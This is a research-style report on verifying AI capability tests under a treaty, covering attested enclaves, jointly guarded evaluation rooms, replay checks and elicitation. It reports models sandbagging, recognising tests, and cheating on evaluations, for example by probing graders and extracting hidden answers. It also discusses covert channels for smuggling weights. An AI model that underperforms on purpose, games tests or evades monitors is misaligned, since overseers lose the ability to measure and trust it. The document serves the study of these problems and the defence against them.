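Once that comparison works, random selection can make it more useful. The states could buy 100 chips, pick 90 at random to take apart and scan, and use the other ten. A single doctored chip would have a 10% chance of ending up in the test machine. If the factory had put the backdoor in every chip, one good scan would find it. But an open design cannot stop State A from attacking the finished chip, and an open design with deterministic memory encryption would have the same weakness as Intel's.

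*Short-lived keys* limit how long a stolen key is useful. They help most if the key was stolen before the states secured the machine, because a new key created afterwards makes the stolen one worthless. They help much less if State A still has access to the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so even a key that expired every day would leave plenty of time to steal it. If State A has the root seed, it can also derive the new keys.

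Someone also has to certify each new key. If the manufacturer does, State B must again trust the manufacturer. Inspectors from both states could instead watch the machine create the key and certify it themselves, but the attestation would then depend more on the inspectors than on the chip.

*Revocation*, in which the manufacturer publishes a list of keys that verifiers should reject, works only if someone discovers that a key was stolen. The TEE.fail researchers ran a bot that made fake reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its list in response, but warned that verification software with an old copy would keep accepting the fakes. A state that stole a key for one important test would keep the theft secret.

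### Can a treaty rely on enclaves?

Gloria Z believes enclave attestation can eventually withstand a state that owns the machine, and calls the security problems "numerous and fixable". On this view, a long record of flaws does not show that the approach is broken, since any complex system has bugs and closed designs slow down the people looking for them. Commercial demand will also pay for much of the work. AI systems that are good at finding vulnerabilities make attacks worse but also speed up repairs.

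*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supports a similar position, though it sets a lower standard for treaty hardware. It argues that the hardware should be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspection, because no hardware can be completely tamper-proof. A state may hesitate to cheat if it is likely to get caught. Even by that standard, the paper rates enclaves on AI chips as still needing research before governments can use them.

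Harack rejects enclaves for use between great powers, and some researchers propose designs that need no shared chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that reports from trusted hardware inside an adversary's data centre are probably insufficient on their own. It adds that measurements from outside the hardware, such as power use, are likely to be harder to manipulate in some ways. Such measurements suit limits on training better than capability tests, because a power meter can show that a chip was busy but not whether the model passed 217 questions.

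Baker and colleagues treat security features on the chip as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide evidence on its own, but expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They also warn that states may have to replace insecure AI chips.

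Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. Vendors can patch firmware, and they could build memory encryption that checks whether data is current, though this would somewhat reduce speed or capacity. The manufacturer's power to certify keys, however, is part of the design, and Gloria Z lists it among the problems with no settled solution. None of these sources recommends that a rival state rely solely on a report from one of today's commercial enclaves in the prover's own building.

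They disagree more about whether improved enclaves are worth waiting for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that governance features built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. A treaty that monitors all large-scale computing would have to wait for both stages. A capability test needs only one secure machine for each model, so it could use the first chips produced, if the two states could agree on who would make and guard them.

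## Evaluation sites that need no chip both sides trust

At a jointly controlled evaluation site, each of the two states brings its own computer into a guarded room. All the computers do the same calculation, and nothing leaves unless their results match. The states don't have to agree on whose chip to trust, because each relies on its own machine, the guards and some simple optical parts.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this idea to whole data centres. It assumes that a state will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. A single failed attempt would expose such a state, so several imperfect checks together may deter it.

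### Recording what crosses the boundary

The design starts with a record of everything that enters or leaves a cluster of AI chips. Inspectors make sure the cluster's only outside connections are a few optical fibres, and fit each fibre with a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic. The tap is a fixed circuit with no software to attack. It hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends State B only the hashes. State A stores the traffic, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.

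State A needs to know that State B's taps transmit only hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light between two fibres, gives State A a copy of the tap's output to compare with its own hashes. State B could still hide a message in the timing or the fine properties of the light, so State A's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back, and sets the timing when it sends the signal on. Another splitter lets State B confirm that the hashes came through unchanged.

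Both states can inspect a splitter under a microscope, but a processor is much harder to check. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by altering only the chemical doping of its silicon, a change that even an electron microscope can hardly detect.

State A could also hide messages in the cluster's own traffic, perhaps to extract the results of a forbidden training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that overwrites the header fields a sender can normally choose and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the new values must be random, because predictable ones would make connections easier to hijack. The two states generate these random values jointly, as they do the random string ρ.

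### Repeating the work in a closed room

State B later picks some of the hashes at random and asks State A to account for them. The request enters an isolated room in State A's data centre through a *data diode*, a link that carries signals in only one direction. State A supplies the matching traffic and the settings needed to repeat the computation.

The room holds at least three computer systems, one from each state and one from a third party. They should share as little hardware and software as possible, so that one flaw can't compromise all three. Each system checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the model again and compares the output with the record. It then applies the treaty's rule, for example by checking whether the model is on a permitted list. If all three results match, the result leaves the room on fibres that both states monitor.

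A computer simple enough to trust is too slow to run a large model, so each system pairs a small trusted device with an ordinary AI server. The device gives the server the inputs but not the output State A claimed, so a compromised server can't copy the expected answer.

If State A can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the room can't reproduce an output, the cause may be cheating or a technical fault, so an investigation follows. If the three systems disagree, nothing leaves the room. State B's machine could cause disagreements on purpose, and each disagreement would leak one bit to State B, so the treaty has to limit how many are allowed.

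If 3,000 random checks find no problem, State B can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is.

### Running a capability test in the room

A capability test is small enough to run entirely inside the room, whereas monitoring a data centre requires sampling because nobody can repeat all its work. For a model like Llama 4 Maverick, the billion-token test would take about 35 H100-hours, or less than five hours on an eight-chip server. Running the whole test in the room would also hide the questions from State A's staff, who would have access to all of them if State A ran the test first and the room only checked samples.

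The draft doesn't describe a capability test, but its parts could work together as follows.

State A, State B and a third state each bring a trusted device and an AI server. A full test has no earlier answer that could be withheld from the servers and used to check them, so protection against a dishonest server comes from comparing the results of all three. If all three servers use NVIDIA chips, a single backdoor could affect every result. The room should be in State A, so that the weights never leave its territory, and all three states should provide guards.

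State A brings the weights and its inference software, and the test author brings the question bank, answer key and grader. Each system checks these against C_W and C_T, uses ρ to draw the 400 items, runs the harness and grades the answers.

*Output.* Only the yes-or-no verdict, the commitments, ρ and τ leave the room. All three trusted devices could sign the verdict, so a state joining the treaty later could rely on whichever signer it trusted.

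By the end of the test, State B's machine has held State A's weights and State A's machine has held State B's questions, so neither state can let the other take back its machine. They can leave the machines under joint guard for the next test or destroy them.

They could also wipe the machines by filling all the memory with random data, then check the wipe by requesting random pieces of that data under a tight deadline. A machine that still held other data would lack room for all the random data and would fail some requests. The draft estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives. These drives may contain spare capacity that the wipe can't reach, so using machines without drives, or shredding the drives, would be safer.

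### Why an exact repeat is hard

The three servers have to produce the same answers, but a model's rounding errors can change with the *batch size*, the number of requests a chip handles together, because the software uses different routines for different sizes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model with greedy decoding gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs.

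Mixture-of-experts models can add another source of variation. If an expert can take only a limited number of tokens, other requests in the batch may affect which expert a token goes to. Replaying one request alone could then use different weights from the original run. To avoid this, State A would have to record the whole batch.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the variation is predictable. Ordinary serving software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of chip, the software versions, the format of the weights, the way the model was split across chips and the batch size all stayed the same. In tests that included DeepSeek and Kimi models, the content of neighbouring requests never changed a result. The only randomness came from certain routines for compressed weights, in which parallel threads add their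 results in whatever order they finish. State A can avoid those routines. Of the other factors, only the batch size changes during a run, so it is the only extra number State A has to log at each step.

With that information, a different kind of chip can repeat the run. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several generations of NVIDIA chips. It reproduced a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model bit for bit. China could therefore check an American GPU's calculation on a Chinese processor, and the three systems in the room wouldn't all need NVIDIA hardware. However, the program is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed. It must also imitate each routine exactly, so State A would need to disclose any secret routines or run the test with public ones.

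The states can also restrict the software so that results don't vary. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the exact driver version and bans non-deterministic routines, so the check only has to compare two strings of bytes. Routines that give the same result for any batch size have reduced throughput by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports little loss with newer ones. Even a 20% reduction would matter little for a single test. An integer surrogate would also avoid the problem, but it is a slightly different model.

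### What a tolerance lets through

If the states can't repeat a run exactly, they can accept results that nearly match. In the method Karvonen and colleagues propose, the verifier runs the recorded reply through its own copy of the model with the same random seed. At each token, it measures how far the recorded choice scores below the copy's own choice. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. Honest runs on trusted hardware show how large a gap to allow.

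The method reliably detects within 300 tokens that a model has been compressed to 4 bits. But if the honest runs come from different types of chip, the allowed gap has to be wider. For one mixture-of-experts model, the wider gap made it hard to detect a small change in temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that rounding errors also grow with the number of layers the verifier recomputes before comparing results. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the errors by three to four orders of magnitude. The states could therefore allow a smaller gap by comparing more often or calculating more precisely, but both take more work.

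Even a small tolerance can undermine a test if State A writes the answers itself and the room only checks them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a replay check leaves about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. A 500-token answer could then have about 2⁵⁰ acceptable versions, and State A could search for one that ends with the letter it wants. The same freedom could help State A smuggle data past the taps. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 megabits a second in its replies, enough to send a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

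Running the whole test in the room prevents State A from choosing among answers. But if the servers round differently, one may count 217 passes and another 216, when the threshold is 217. The treaty could accept a result that two of the three servers agree on, but then a single dishonest server could decide the outcome whenever the other two disagree.

### What engineers have built so far

No one has built a complete site, but work on the parts has begun. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article from August, profiles a small group of engineers working on the technology. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run early memory-wiping experiments and compared ways to tap data-centre fibres. It is also studying whether passive splitters work at the highest link speeds.

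The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single data-centre link can carry 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have already built a device that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months, but people would still need to test it by trying to break it.

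At a workshop in May, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for repeating model runs despite non-determinism. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that many of the approaches discussed there were not yet ready for use at scale.

A sensor on a chip's power supply could independently check for secret training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's current and fitted a statistical model to its permitted work. The resulting monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted requests, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the monitor may later treat training as normal, so the states would need to make that recording together.

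David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, since the tools for checking what they do aren't ready. A capability test is an easier starting point because it needs only one room and involves only running a model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says checking training is arguably more demanding, and warns against relying mostly on checks that monitored chips only run permitted models. If State B wanted to train the model further to look for hidden abilities, the room would also have to repeat that training exactly.

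### What warhead inspectors tried

Arms-control researchers have spent about three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust. CIVET, an American information barrier, uses simple hardware and jointly developed software to analyse radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only a pass or fail. A related system, TRIS, uses custom hardware to make one fixed comparison of a compressed radiation spectrum. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that these attempts have failed for anything beyond extremely simple chips. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

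Britain and Norway began joint trials in 2007 to test whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify a warhead's dismantlement without learning its design. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and British inspectors following a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Engineers from both countries had developed an information barrier with a gamma-ray detector and simple electronics.

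Joint design doesn't fully solve the custody problem. The host can't let inspectors take home a detector that has measured a real warhead, and the inspectors can't fully trust one that has been in the host's hands. One remedy is to choose the detector at random from several identical units and let the inspectors take the unused ones home to dismantle. The states could do the same with the trusted devices for an AI test.

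The zero-knowledge protocol that Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in 2014 uses detectors with no electronics. A beam of high-energy neutrons passes through the warhead into an array of detectors filled with a gel, where neutrons leave visible bubbles. On its own, the pattern of bubbles would reveal the warhead's structure, so the host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles to make the expected total for a genuine warhead the same in every detector.

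Suppose that number is 1,000. A detector behind thick metal might expect 200 new bubbles and start with about 800, while one behind a gap might expect 700 and start with about 300. Both end up near 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform pattern. If the host has removed some of the metal and 350 new bubbles form instead of 200, the first detector shows about 1,150. Random variation is only about 32 bubbles (the square root of 1,000), so the extra 150 stand out. The preloads also vary randomly, in a way that gives every detector's total the same variation, so the variation reveals nothing.

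A host could also prepare preloads that suit a fake warhead. The inspector guards against this by choosing at random which detectors measure which object. This works because one of the objects is a warhead already accepted as genuine. In 2016 physicists demonstrated the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

### What changes when the object is a file

The bubble detectors work without electronics because the inspector only has to compare two objects. A capability test needs trillions of calculations, so the room has to contain processors. The room's optical splitters and data diodes are the closest equivalent to the bubble detectors, but they control only where information goes. Confidence in the verdict comes from using three separate computers.

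Identifying the object is easier for AI. Warhead inspectors need a genuine warhead for comparison, whereas a hash identifies a model exactly.

Enforcement is harder for AI models than for warheads because model weights can be copied. Inspectors can seal a warhead, follow it to the dismantling plant and confirm that its parts no longer form a weapon. Destroying the weights in the test room, however, doesn't affect State A's other copies. A claim that a model crossed the threshold can still trigger a halt, but the halt then has to apply to chips and training runs.

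A leak of model weights would also be worse than a leak of a warhead design, because someone who learns the design still needs plutonium and a factory, while a stolen copy of the weights will run on any suitable computer. The size of the weights gives them some protection, since a hidden channel carrying 1,000 bits a second would need about 500 years to transmit two terabytes. The same channel could transmit 400 test questions of 2,000 characters each in less than two hours, so a slow leak threatens State B's questions more than State A's weights.

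## Why a genuine run can still mismeasure capability

Suppose State B accepts that the committed model ran, that nobody changed its answers and that the program counted them correctly. It still has to decide what the score shows about the model's ability. A score depends on the model and on how the evaluator uses it, including the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and any further training. Evaluators call the search for the combination that brings out a model's best performance *elicitation*. If *S*(*W*, *e*) is the score that weights *W* would earn on average with method *e*, the model's capability is the highest such score:

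*C*(*W*) = max over *e* of *S*(*W*, *e*)

An attested run measures the score for one method. If that score reaches τ, the capability does too, however odd the prompt was, so a crossing claim needs only one method that works. A score below τ doesn't establish a non-crossing claim, because that claim covers every method anyone might try later, and one of them might reach τ.

The argument for crossing claims holds only if the test is sound, the model has not seen it, and the method does not supply the ability itself. If the prompt contains a thousand-page laboratory manual, State B could fairly object that the ability came from the manual rather than the model. The treaty can avoid this dispute by applying the threshold to the model and harness together and requiring State A to commit to both before the questions are drawn. A harness fixed that early can contain general knowledge but not the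 answers to unseen questions.

As a rough calculation, suppose State B thinks a model is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, and the test gives the wrong result 5% of the time in either case. Whether the model passes or fails, State B can then be 95% sure that the result is correct. Now add a 40% chance that a model above the threshold is hiding its ability and will fail. A pass still makes State B 92% sure that the model is above the threshold, but after a failure, the chance that it is above rises from 5% to 31%.

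A pass is weaker evidence if the test has leaked. If there is a 40% chance that a model below the threshold has learned the answers, a pass can make State B only 69% sure that the model crossed the threshold. The advantage of crossing claims therefore depends on keeping the test secret. Two states can do a lot to protect a test they control, but they have no comparable way to find everything a model might be able to do.

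### Weak elicitation

A capable model can fail even when everyone wants it to do well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave several honest models a short round of further training, or *fine-tuning*, on a single worked answer. One gained ten percentage points on hard science questions, and an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 gained ten on reasoning puzzles. On the 400-item test, that gain would take a model from 180 passes, which would give a non-crossing verdict, to 220, which would give a crossing verdict.

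Better prompts can't reliably replace training. The same researchers tried many prompts, including Bible verses, and found that different honest models improved with different prompts, some of them unrelated to the task. The states therefore can't assume that one agreed standard prompt will elicit every model's best performance.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) points out that an evaluator that can only send questions and read answers gets a lower bound on capability. Changing the weights or the activations gives a more cautious estimate of what the model could do. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term *de facto white-box access* for letting an evaluator run any process on a model without being able to copy it. An enclave or a jointly controlled room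 could provide this access, so keeping the weights secret does not have to limit State B to asking questions.

The treaty could then replace "the model failed" with the more useful statement "no procedure on an agreed list raised the score to τ". The list might contain several prompts, tool sets and fine-tuning recipes. An enclave could run them all on the committed weights and release one verdict for the whole list.

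Trying a long list of procedures gives an incapable model more chances to pass by luck. Taylor and colleagues kept the training checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation itself, which also inflates the result. A treaty test should choose the best procedure on practice questions and then score it once on fresh ones. Someone could still invent a better procedure a month after the verdict, so State A should keep the committed weights to let the states repeat the test with it.

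### Sandbagging arranged by the developer

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's true ability on a test. A developer can train a model to sandbag, and every later proof about that model will still be valid.

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how precisely a developer can set a model's score. They built a set of 1,985 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning and tool use, and weakened a small Qwen model that normally answered 90% of the reasoning questions correctly. On questions they had not used for calibration, the weakened model missed its target scores by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Telling a model to do worse was much less precise. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% when told to aim for 60% of its normal performance, and 22% when told to aim for 40%.

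State A could therefore make a strong model appear to fall just short of the threshold. A secret question bank makes this harder, because the average error rose to 14.2 points when Gan and colleagues used the same settings on other benchmarks. But State A doesn't need an exact score. If it aims for 20 points below the threshold, a 14-point error still leaves the score below the threshold.

A model's mistakes sometimes reveal that it was deliberately weakened. On multiple-choice questions, a heavily weakened model put up to 97% of its new errors on the same letter, while no naturally weak model put as many as 30% on one. An enclave could run this check without revealing any answers. But it wouldn't stop a careful state, because Gan and colleagues also found that such checks fail against someone who knows about them and compensates. When people sorted the reasoning mistakes by type, the weakened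 model had the same mix as a truly weaker one.

Taylor and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran a contest to test whether sandbagging can be detected. The red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged by imitating a weaker model on some or all of the tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models and concluded that the only model fit for release was Cedar, which was sandbagging on nearly everything.

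The blue team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. This time it caught Cedar, because a single worked answer raised Cedar's scores sharply. It still classified only two of the five models correctly. It had no time to try the method on Oak, the second sandbagger, which underperformed only on hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

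The results are bad for detecting sandbagging but fairly good for a treaty, because State B doesn't need to know whether a low score was deliberate if it can bring out the hidden ability and measure it. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models. Training on a different test did not reliably expose a model that sandbagged on only one subject, so the training answers have to come from the subject the treaty covers.

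### What fine-tuning and access to internals recover

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely used way to recover hidden ability. The trainer shows the model correct answers and adjusts its weights to make such answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning is less reliable for this purpose because it rewards good answers that the model itself produces, so there is nothing to reward if the model never produces one. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good answers and then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning. Some resisted throughout, including one that stayed well below its normal level on a programming task for more than 500 training steps. Another got worse on biology questions in the test setting even though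 training rewarded correct answers.

Supervised fine-tuning recovered hidden ability in the same kinds of models. On the biology questions, accuracy in the test setting rose from 80% to 98% within ten steps. On a coding benchmark, models that had hidden their ability recovered it within about 80 to 100 steps. The coding models were trained on quality-filtered demonstrations from a smaller model, so State B may be able to recover a strong model's hidden ability with examples from a weaker one.

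Le and colleagues changed activations instead of weights in eleven models that answered well only when the input contained a password. In one model, one combination of activations had a value of about −28 when the model was underperforming and +68 when it was answering properly. Accuracy stayed low as the researchers raised this value, then jumped when the value was about 60% of the way from −28 to +68. Setting such values in a few layers to the levels they had when the models answered properly recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance across the eleven models.

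The method needs examples of the same model answering honestly, which State A may not provide. It recovered only 44% of the gap in one model that other researchers released. The method failed completely against a more elaborate form of suppression, which redirects activations every time the model runs.

*Attested fine-tuning* could make these methods part of a treaty test. State A's weights and the test author's demonstrations would enter the enclave. The enclave would train the model with an agreed recipe, test it on fresh questions and then erase it. The 18% to 32% training slowdown that Tinfoil measured would matter little for a short run. Zero-knowledge proofs are less suitable for now because provers such as FlashProve and Sable support running a model but not training it.

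The two states would also have to agree on how to tell whether training revealed an ability or taught it. Oak gained about 35 points from fine-tuning, but only 13 from its trigger. On tic-tac-toe, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves. A treaty can limit the number of examples and training steps and keep the demonstrations separate from the scored questions. But if the purpose is to learn what a thief or a careless customer could do with the model, an ability that a few examples can add should count even if training taught it.

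Attested fine-tuning would rule out the simplest ways of hiding ability, but the evidence for this comes from models that researchers locked on purpose. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than ones whose sandbagging arises in other ways. The method also needs correct demonstrations, which may not exist if the model can do something that no person or weaker model can.

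### Models that hold back or recognise the test

An honest developer may still wrongly report that a model fell short of the threshold if the model holds back on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could evade monitors built to catch this. That result doesn't show that the model tends to underperform without being told to. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reason openly about holding back during training if they learn enough about how that training works. The models did so more often when they found this information in their environment than when it was included in their instructions.

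Models that try to game tests may also misjudge the evaluator, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did, according to the news site Forkast. If a model is hiding its ability from its own developer, State A has as much reason as State B to find out, and would probably welcome attested fine-tuning.

A model that holds back only during tests must be able to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how often each model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest release from each major company scored highest in its family.

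Some models also say that they suspect a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra in six simulated environments. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When OpenAI replayed its employees' real coding tasks in a simulation, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for its predecessor. It had been 0.76% in the original tasks, so even a close copy of real work can look artificial to a model.

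*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. More reassuringly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models say they are being tested, and other work that treats recognising a test and acting on it as separate abilities. Awareness is also less of a problem for capability tests than for tests of good conduct, because a model that knows it is being tested may simply try harder.

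A treaty test would be very easy to recognise because it would consist of hundreds of exam questions in a sealed machine, run by a harness that both states have read. That openness protects State B from a hidden program, but it also lets State A see exactly what a test looks like. Jang and colleagues trained one model to underperform only when a coding task mentioned a toolkit that safety evaluators commonly use. The model normally passed about 65% of the checks on its code, but only about 20% when the task named the toolkit.

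The states could disguise some questions as ordinary work and compare the results, but they probably could not hide the whole test from a frontier model. The better remedy is again to fine-tune the model on correct answers in the test setting, so that recognising the test no longer lowers its score. Evaluators can also adjust the activations linked to test awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which this adjustment made a model behave during a test as it did with real users. Neither method would rule out a way of hiding that had not been tested.

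### Leaked questions and narrow training

A state that wants to fake a crossing has to get a weak model to pass. The simplest way is to train it on the questions before committing to its weights. Suppose a model can really answer 40% of a question bank, but State A has obtained and memorised the answers to 30% of it. The expected score is

0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 40% = 58%

or 232 passes out of 400, well above the 217 needed for a crossing.

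As a remedy, the test author could write some of the bank's questions after State A publishes C_W, and the program could score old and new questions separately. With 200 of each, the model above would pass about 58% of the old questions and 40% of the new ones. The standard error of the difference is about five points, so chance alone would very rarely produce an 18-point gap. The program could require a pass on the new questions alone and still release only a single bit.

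The new questions must be as hard as the old ones and differ from them in substance, because a model that memorised published questions may still pass reworded versions. For a crossing claim, State B should write the new questions, since State A would then need a spy to obtain them. State A could inspect a sample, as it would with the rest of the bank.

Narrow training is harder to rule out than memorisation. State A could train a model on thousands of similar questions until it was very good at that type of exam and little else. Every answer would be genuine, but the model might still be useless to someone trying to build a weapon. A treaty can require passes on several kinds of test and keep some of the formats secret until after the commitment. This makes faking harder, because a model that can pass enough varied and unfamiliar tests has the general ability the treaty covers.

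### Mistakes in the test itself

Attestation can also miss ordinary mistakes. AISI once ran a cybersecurity test that its staff had accidentally made unsolvable. OpenAI corrected the GPT-6 Astra results on a health benchmark nearly three weeks after publication because of a faulty configuration. In both cases, an enclave would have signed the wrong scores because it would have run what its owners gave it.

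A trial run on models with known abilities before the treaty test would catch many of these mistakes. A strong public model should pass the easy items, and a small one should fail the hard ones. After the verdict, the states can also show a random sample of graded answers to reviewers from both sides, though those questions must then be retired. These checks will miss a fault that affects only models stronger than any the reviewers have seen.

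### An attested pass can be an attested cheat

A model can also pass by breaking the rules of the task. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time, without being told to. In the misconfigured cybersecurity test, one model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

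A capability estimate can depend heavily on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that it can complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If a treaty set a threshold of 100 hours, the same runs could place the model above or below it, depending on how cheating was counted.

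METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The more often a model cheats, the more its score can be inflated. The table applies four hypothetical cheating rates to the 400-item test, for a model that appears to pass 230 items. It shows the worst case, in which every attempt to cheat turns a failure into a pass.

| Runs with cheating | Expected cheats in 400 runs | Honest passes left out of 230 |
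|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 226 |
| 4% | 16 | 214 |
| 8% | 32 | 198 |
| 50% | 200 | 30 |

The model would still have the 217 passes needed for a crossing only at the lowest rate. Real losses would probably be smaller, since many attempts fail and a multiple-choice exam has fewer shortcuts than an agent task. But a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave's report would be valid in every row, because the committed model did produce those answers.

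The design of the test can prevent some cheating. A sealed environment stops a model from searching the internet for solutions, one of the common cheating methods AISI saw. Other models probed the evaluation software for answers, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained one. A treaty test should therefore keep the answer key and grader in a separate enclave from the model. The model would send its finished answer to that enclave and get nothing back until the test ended.

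Someone also has to check the transcripts for cheating, because asking the model is not enough. The models in AISI's experiments described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI uses another model to search for suspicious actions and has people check the results, but says its monitor may still miss some cases.

A reviewing model could run inside the enclave, so neither state would have to show the other its transcripts. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for commercial agents, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. The system produces a signed report stating that a particular safety filter checked a reply. It detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter's code, the reply or the report, and increased response time by 34% on average.

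The signature proves that the filter ran, but not that it judged correctly. One filter caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. If a model checking for cheating did equally badly on the 32 cheats that an 8% rate would produce, it would miss about 15 and wrongly flag about 12 honest passes. Jin and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer can practise against an open filter. The states could draw the reviewing model at random after the run, as with the auditor in a box, and send doubtful cases to human reviewers in a jointly guarded room.

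The treaty must also specify how to score a detected cheat. It should count as a failure when the claim is that the model crossed the threshold, but scoring it that way in a non-crossing claim would reward State A for training its model to cheat in obvious ways, because the reviewers would strike out passes that the model could have earned honestly. In a non-crossing claim, the cheat should count as a pass, or the model should repeat the task after the states close the loophole. The right score also depends on what the test measures. A model that breaks into the grader has shown no knowledge of biology, but it has shown some of the skill that a cyberattack threshold is meant to measure.

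### From a test score to a biological danger

Even a clean score may not measure the danger that led the states to sign the treaty. Written biology tests are cheap to run and easy to attest, but the danger is that a model will help someone carry out laboratory work.

A model's benchmark score can differ widely from its practical capability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The biology questions that Jang and colleagues used come from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark meant as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. An open model with 14 billion parameters and a simulated search tool reached 98% on those questions after brief fine-tuning. A treaty that called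 for a halt at 90% on such a test could have stopped AI development over a small model, even though much larger ones had not significantly helped novices complete the laboratory tasks.

The laboratory trial could also have missed a real effect. With two equal groups of about 76 people, the 95% margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 16 percentage points if half the participants succeed, and about 10 points if a tenth do. A result of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out some real help. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. It covered only novices, and a model that gave them little help might still be valuable to a trained biologist who was stuck on one step.

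An attested pipeline can include better substitutes for laboratory work, such as questions about why an experiment failed, but it can't show how well those substitutes predict what people do in a laboratory. That requires trials with human participants, which need observers as well as proofs. The states would have to repeat these trials as models and users improved.

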